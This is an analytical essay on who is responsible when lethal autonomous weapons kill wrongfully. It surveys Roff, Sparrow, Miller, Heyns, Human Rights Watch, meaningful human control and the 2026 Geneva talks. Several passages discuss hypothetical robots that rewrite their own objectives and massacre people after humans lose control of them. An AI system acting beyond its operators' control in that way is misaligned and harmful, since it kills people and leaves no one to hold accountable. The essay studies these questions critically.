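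Calling these deaths accidents does not refute Roff's legal claim. If a robot kills wrongfully even though everyone met the required standard, nobody is guilty, as Roff predicts. The disagreement is about whether that is tolerable. Simpson and Müller concede in a note that there may be a case for the law to demand perfect reliability even where morality does not, because this could greatly reduce unjust deaths. That would be a form of strict liability, which Roff rejects for commanders.

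### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming the programmer or the machine, and agree that simply assigning the blame to the commander would be unfair. They think he overlooks the possibility that someone could agree beforehand to take the blame. As a condition of office, a president or general would have to accept blame or praise for whatever the robots did. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, because the signer needs no causal link to the killing beyond the agreement. If nobody is willing to sign, they argue, the army should not deploy the robots.

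The proposal addresses Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since consent can make an otherwise unfair arrangement fair. Champagne and Tonkens compare the signer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's actions as part of the job. But someone can agree to be punished without deserving it. If a friend volunteered to serve a murderer's sentence, the victim's family could still complain that the wrong person was in prison. The signer might deserve blame for recklessly deploying the robots, but the reason would then be the risk, as in Himmelreich's argument, and having signed would add little to that blame.

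An older philosophical dispute helps explain this disagreement. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), distinguish being responsible from holding someone responsible. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and blame should follow those facts. On the other, which goes back to an influential 1962 paper by Peter Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. The blank check fits the second view better, since Champagne and Tonkens think people can create the link between the signer and the killing by agreement.

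Practices of blaming can be mistaken, though. Oimann and Tollon note that it would be absurd to think young children responsible just because most people had started blaming them. Those who hold the second view usually answer that blame must also be fitting, but it is hard to see how signing a document could by itself make blame for a massacre fitting.

Oimann and Tollon place Roff, with Sparrow, among those who think facts about people come first. They report that Roff distinguishes moral autonomy from machine autonomy, the ability to act without anyone's direct influence. On their reading, robots are not responsible because they lack moral autonomy, and manufacturers, programmers and commanders are not responsible because they lack control. This is probably the chapter's argument, since it fits the pages on "autonomy" and "autonomous" that Wood cites. If so, signing to accept responsibility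 in advance does not answer it, because a signature gives nobody more control over the robot.

Signing also would not make anyone guilty under the existing law of command responsibility. A state could pass a law that made signers guilty regardless of fault, but this would be strict liability with consent, and Roff's objection to strict liability would still apply. Champagne and Tonkens do seem right, however, to expect that signers would work hard to make sure the robots behave properly, because care reduces the chance of a massacre even if it is no defence after one. The document might also help a prosecutor under existing law if it recorded what the signer knew about the robots' failures.

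Governments could instead compensate victims without blaming anyone. This avoids punishing the innocent, but Danaher argued in a 2016 paper that people also want to punish a wrongdoer when someone does serious harm. If a robot does the harm and no human deserves punishment, compensation leaves that wish unmet, which Danaher calls a "retribution gap". The gap is a political problem, since angry people may look for a scapegoat, but it is less clearly a moral one, because a wish to punish is not a reason to punish someone who has done nothing wrong.

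Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that several people can be responsible together. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a terrorist laying a bomb, analysts study the video, a commander orders a drone strike and an operator fires. Miller argues that they kill the man jointly and share moral responsibility for it, and that this doesn't require a group mind separate from the group's members. For unpredictable autonomous weapons, Miller assigns responsibility to politicians, commanders, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew, or in the case of the authorities should have known, how badly things could go.

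The members of the drone crew all help to kill a man they have identified, whereas the people who build and deploy a robot that later massacres prisoners share only the decision to take a risk. Miller's argument therefore depends, like Himmelreich's, on the claim that taking the risk is enough to make them responsible. Including more people who took the risk does not add anyone who chose the massacre, but it does prevent an army from putting all the blame on one officer when many people approved the weapon.

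Miller concludes that there is no gap in moral responsibility, "even if there is a legal responsibility gap". This answers Sparrow but does not refute Roff's claim. Miller suggests that institutions could narrow the legal gap by attaching joint duties to particular jobs and holding people accountable for failing to fulfil them. Miller still considers lethal weapons that no human can override morally unacceptable, partly because they are inconsistent with meaningful human control. This is the proposed requirement that humans keep enough control over each use of force to be responsible for it.

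## The chapter's use in policy and Roff's later work

Christof Heyns, then the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on unlawful killings, cited a draft of Roff's chapter in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He cited it when discussing who would be legally responsible for deaths that lethal autonomous robots cause. He also asked states to impose national moratoria on aspects of these weapons and called for an expert panel to work out an international policy.

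### Heyns on legal responsibility

Heyns assumes that robots have no moral agency and so cannot be responsible for a death. The remaining candidates for responsibility are programmers, the people who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the robots, and political leaders. This list is longer than Sparrow's, and Sparrow's argument works only if his list is complete.

Heyns writes that command responsibility "should be considered as a possible solution", citing page 14 of Roff's draft and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The citation of Roff is surprising because she argues in her 2011 abstract that the doctrine cannot apply to robots, but the footnote shows only that the draft discussed the doctrine, not whether she thought it could apply. Heyns himself immediately questions whether commanders will understand a robot's programming well enough to be guilty under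 the doctrine, which requires that they knew or should have known about the crime.

His doubt is milder than Roff's. Better training could help a commander who does not understand the software, but it would not help if learning makes the robot uncontrollable. But the two problems are likely to get worse together. Justice in Conflict cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's point that more complex weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably.

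Heyns considers making programmers and manufacturers pay civil damages under a scheme similar to strict product liability. But courts have hardly tested product liability law on robots, and probably no single person understands how all of a robot's components interact. Victims would also have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

Heyns concludes that if every candidate for responsibility is inappropriate or impractical, there will be a "responsibility vacuum" and robots can be used with impunity. He adds that if a weapon's nature makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, its use should count as unethical and unlawful. He cites Sparrow and another work on robot ethics for this claim, but no treaty, so it is better read as a proposal for what the law should be than as a statement of what it was.

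Heyns also suggests several remedies, which would do different amounts to close the gap that Roff describes.

| Heyns's suggestion | Likely effect on Roff's gap |
|---|---|
| Assign responsibility before using the robot | Identifies a person, but gives that person no more knowledge or control |
| Record every lethal operation and review all the footage | Warns commanders about past crimes, so they can less easily plead ignorance of later ones |
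| Split responsibility among the candidates | Helps only if each of them did something wrong |
| Amend the rules on command responsibility | Could close the gap, but might amount to strict liability |
| Rely more on state responsibility | Could provide compensation, but punishes no individual |

Recording seems the most useful of these for Roff's problem. It could supply some of the missing knowledge without punishing anyone who was not at fault, though it would not help with the first massacre.

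### Human Rights Watch on the accountability gap

Roff was one of two external reviewers of *Mind the Gap*, although Human Rights Watch says the report does not necessarily reflect the reviewers' views. A footnote in the report quotes page 355 of Roff's chapter, where she argues that autonomous weapons "lack this capacity for moral autonomy, and thus responsibility". The quotation confirms Oimann and Tollon's account of why Roff thinks robots are not responsible.

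Human Rights Watch objects that robots cannot commit crimes and that commanders may be unable to stop them. It also asks what would count as a warning. If one robot kills civilians, is the commander on notice about only that robot, or about every robot with the same software? If a robot mistakes a civilian for a soldier, is the commander on notice that a robot might also launch a disproportionate attack?

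Identical software seems a good reason to extend the warning to the whole fleet, because one robot's failure is better evidence about its copies than one soldier's crime is about other soldiers. This reason is weaker if the robots learn separately and come to behave differently.

Human Rights Watch argues that until the commander has a warning, there is an "accountability-free period" in which a robot could commit the same act repeatedly. A commander may also be innocent of a human soldier's unexpected crime, but a court can still convict the soldier.

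Someone who deployed a robot to kill civilians would be directly guilty. But the operator and the programmers could blame one another, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove whose instructions led to the killing.

Civil claims would face other obstacles. The United States has waived some of its immunity from lawsuits, but not for policy decisions, combat activities or claims arising abroad. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and US courts blocked claims against the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence system. Human sailors fired on that aircraft, so these obstacles do not depend on a weapon's autonomy, and banning robots would not remove them.

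Proving that the weapon was defective would also be hard. A court can infer a manufacturing defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills civilians, because the laws of war permit some incidental killing. Victims could instead claim a design defect, but they would need expensive experts and might have no comparable weapon to cite as a safer alternative.

Human Rights Watch prefers a ban on autonomous weapons to a rule limiting them to places without civilians, because armies might ignore the limits once they had the weapons. Even generally responsible armies used cluster munitions widely in populated areas, though supporters used to say armies could confine them to targets in empty deserts.

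### Roff on going to war with robots

Roff's next argument against autonomous weapons, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015), is that a state should not fight even a clearly defensive war if it plans to use them. This argument does not depend on whether anyone is responsible for what the weapons do. *Jus ad bellum* is the set of rules on whether to go to war. Its proportionality rule requires the relevant benefits of a war to be at least as great as its foreseeable harms, compared with not fighting.

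Roff imagines a state that faces an unjust attack and can send robots instead of soldiers. This looks like an easy decision, because the defenders lose nobody. But Roff thinks it looks easy only because it treats the war as having a single round. If the robots fail, the state must either capitulate or send soldiers after all. Where *b* is the benefits and *h* the harms in each round, the proportionality of a two-round war is:

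P = [b(T1) − h(T1)] + [b(T2) − h(T2)]

The war is proportionate only if P is zero or more. Every foreseeable harm counts, but benefits count only if they are connected to the just cause, such as keeping the state's independence. Suppose the robots' round has benefits worth 10 and harms worth 4, so it is proportionate when considered alone. If it leads to a second round with benefits worth 2 and harms worth 12, the benefits total 12 and the harms total 16, so P is −4 and the war is disproportionate.

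Roff expects robots to make later rounds worse. She cites evidence that US drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia created hostility and helped terrorist organisations recruit. Sending robots would also imply that the enemy's lives are not worth risking a human soldier for. Roff had worried about a similar message to strangers when she considered humanitarian intervention. Hatred makes a negotiated peace less likely. Other states would also want such weapons, and the resulting arms race could make war more common.

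This is a good reason not to treat robot wars as harmless, but it does not show that a defensive war fought with robots is always disproportionate. Roff admits the argument is conjectural. She reports that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in negotiated settlements, while about two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. Her example is a war between states, so the first figure seems more relevant. Roff replies in a note that the hatred robots provoke would make such a war more like a civil war, but that claim needs evidence.

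The comparison with not fighting also makes Roff's argument harder to make, because even if robots cause more harm than soldiers would, the war is disproportionate only if the total harm outweighs the benefit of resisting conquest. Now that armies have begun using autonomous weapons, another defender using them would probably add less to an arms race than Roff assumed in 2015.

Roff recognises that it seems perverse to make a state endanger its soldiers when it could send machines. She answers that refusing to risk soldiers may lead to more deaths among the state's people later. Her argument depends largely on that prediction being right.

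### Meaningful human control

In 2016 Roff returned to responsibility, asking how people could keep enough control to be responsible. She and Richard Moyes of the disarmament organisation Article 36 set out a framework in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN delegates. They start from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. Sparrow had raised the second point about pilots who rely on AI.

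Control therefore has to begin before a war and continue after it:

- **Before:** Designers make the weapon predictable, reliable and transparent enough for operators to find out why it acts as it does. The armed forces train its users and limit where they may use it.
- **During:** A commander understands the objective, the weapon and the surroundings, and orders the attack while that information is still current. Timely intervention must also be possible.
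- **After:** An accountability system identifies the people responsible and imposes sanctions that fit the wrongdoing and the harm.

Roff and Moyes think a human must make a legal judgement about each attack. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. A general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

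The law does not say exactly where one attack ends and another begins. A single attack can include several targets, and Roff and Moyes leave open how far apart in space and time those targets may be. They warn that armies could define "attack" so broadly that a commander would know little about what the weapon would encounter. Himmelreich's robot, which patrols a large region and chooses its own targets while out of contact, would pass or fail depending on whether its patrol counted as one attack.

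A requirement of meaningful human control would address Roff's 2034 scenario mainly by preventing it. Robots that rewrite their own objectives are unpredictable, so an army that accepted the requirement could not deploy them. A commander who deployed them anyway would clearly have done wrong, and could be charged if the law made it an offence.

Commanders would know more about what to expect from weapons that do meet the requirement, and there would be less time for things to change between their decision and the attack. But a weapon that passes its tests can still kill the wrong people, and knowing its failure rate would not give a commander notice of a particular crime, which is roughly what the Blaškić judges required. The commander might also still lack control, because Roff and Moyes allow another machine to make the timely intervention, perhaps within picoseconds. That could save lives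 without giving the commander any ability to stop the attack. The framework would therefore narrow the gap, but there would still be some deaths for which no one was guilty.

Roff and Moyes's 2016 paper also classifies the weapons differently from Roff's earlier work. According to Wood, the 2013 chapter calls them "a class of combatants". Roff and Moyes argue that many questions about accountability arise because people now treat the weapons as agents rather than tools. If they are tools, existing law can hold their users to account. If that law proves insufficient, states could refine it using ideas such as recklessness, dereliction of duty or strict liability.

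Strict liability is a surprising addition because the 2011 abstract says it would "vitiate" command responsibility. Roff and Moyes do not discuss the change, though a separate rule for these weapons would avoid the conflict.

Dereliction of duty is closer to Roff's own proposal. The briefing cites an unpublished paper of hers that compares advanced autonomous weapons, for the near term, to the marine mammals that armed forces use to detect divers and locate mines. A commander who failed to train or care for such an animal properly could be guilty of dereliction. Under this approach, courts could punish that failure, but not a commander who had taken proper care.

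### Roff in 2024 and the UN talks

Roff discussed responsibility again in a Carnegie Council interview that she announced in her newsletter in June 2024. By then she had been the primary author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. Roff says there must be ways to hold individuals accountable after something goes wrong, because "we do not hold tools accountable for things". She also says that meaningful human control depends on whether people understand the system, have tested it and have set suitable limits on how far and how long it operates, and that it never required a "human in the loop". *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) similarly argues that people can control a weapon they do not supervise, if it extends their will instead of replacing it.

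Roff doubts that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would work. She points out that in 1944 the Allies defended themselves against German V-1 flying bombs with radar, a computer and shells that detonated near their targets. People switched on the equipment and loaded the guns, but the rest was automatic. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets could therefore outlaw modern missile defence. She also expects the states that have such weapons to stay out of any ban. She prefers agreements among like-minded states to share information and build confidence.

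The latest UN talks support Roff's doubts about agreement on new rules, but not her doubts about demand for them. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that they were to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected.

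The states instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028.

States agree more readily on the principle of human responsibility. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes a broad consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, but adds that this is becoming easier to affirm than to implement. The principle does not by itself answer Roff's argument. It could mean that some human is always responsible under existing law, which she disputes, or that states may use only weapons for which someone can be responsible, which would require limits on the weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that responsibility is meaningful only if it attaches to a judgement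 the commander actually makes.

### The Minab school strike

A recent dispute concerns AI that helps people choose targets. In 2026 a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly killed 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, as SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* notes, and weeks later warned in a new doctrine against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

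If AI recommended the target at Minab and a human approved it, the case more closely resembles Sparrow's pilot, who has to trust a computer's classification, than Roff's robots, which choose to attack civilians after people have lost control of them. Investigators at Minab could ask who approved the target and what that person knew. SoftwareSeni argues that responsibility in such a case depends on whether the person monitoring the AI can realistically spot and veto a bad recommendation in time. That may be difficult, since an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to act on AI recommendations they cannot fully audit.

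A prosecutor might still be unable to convict anyone over Minab if the strike was an honest mistake, but that would be equally true without AI.
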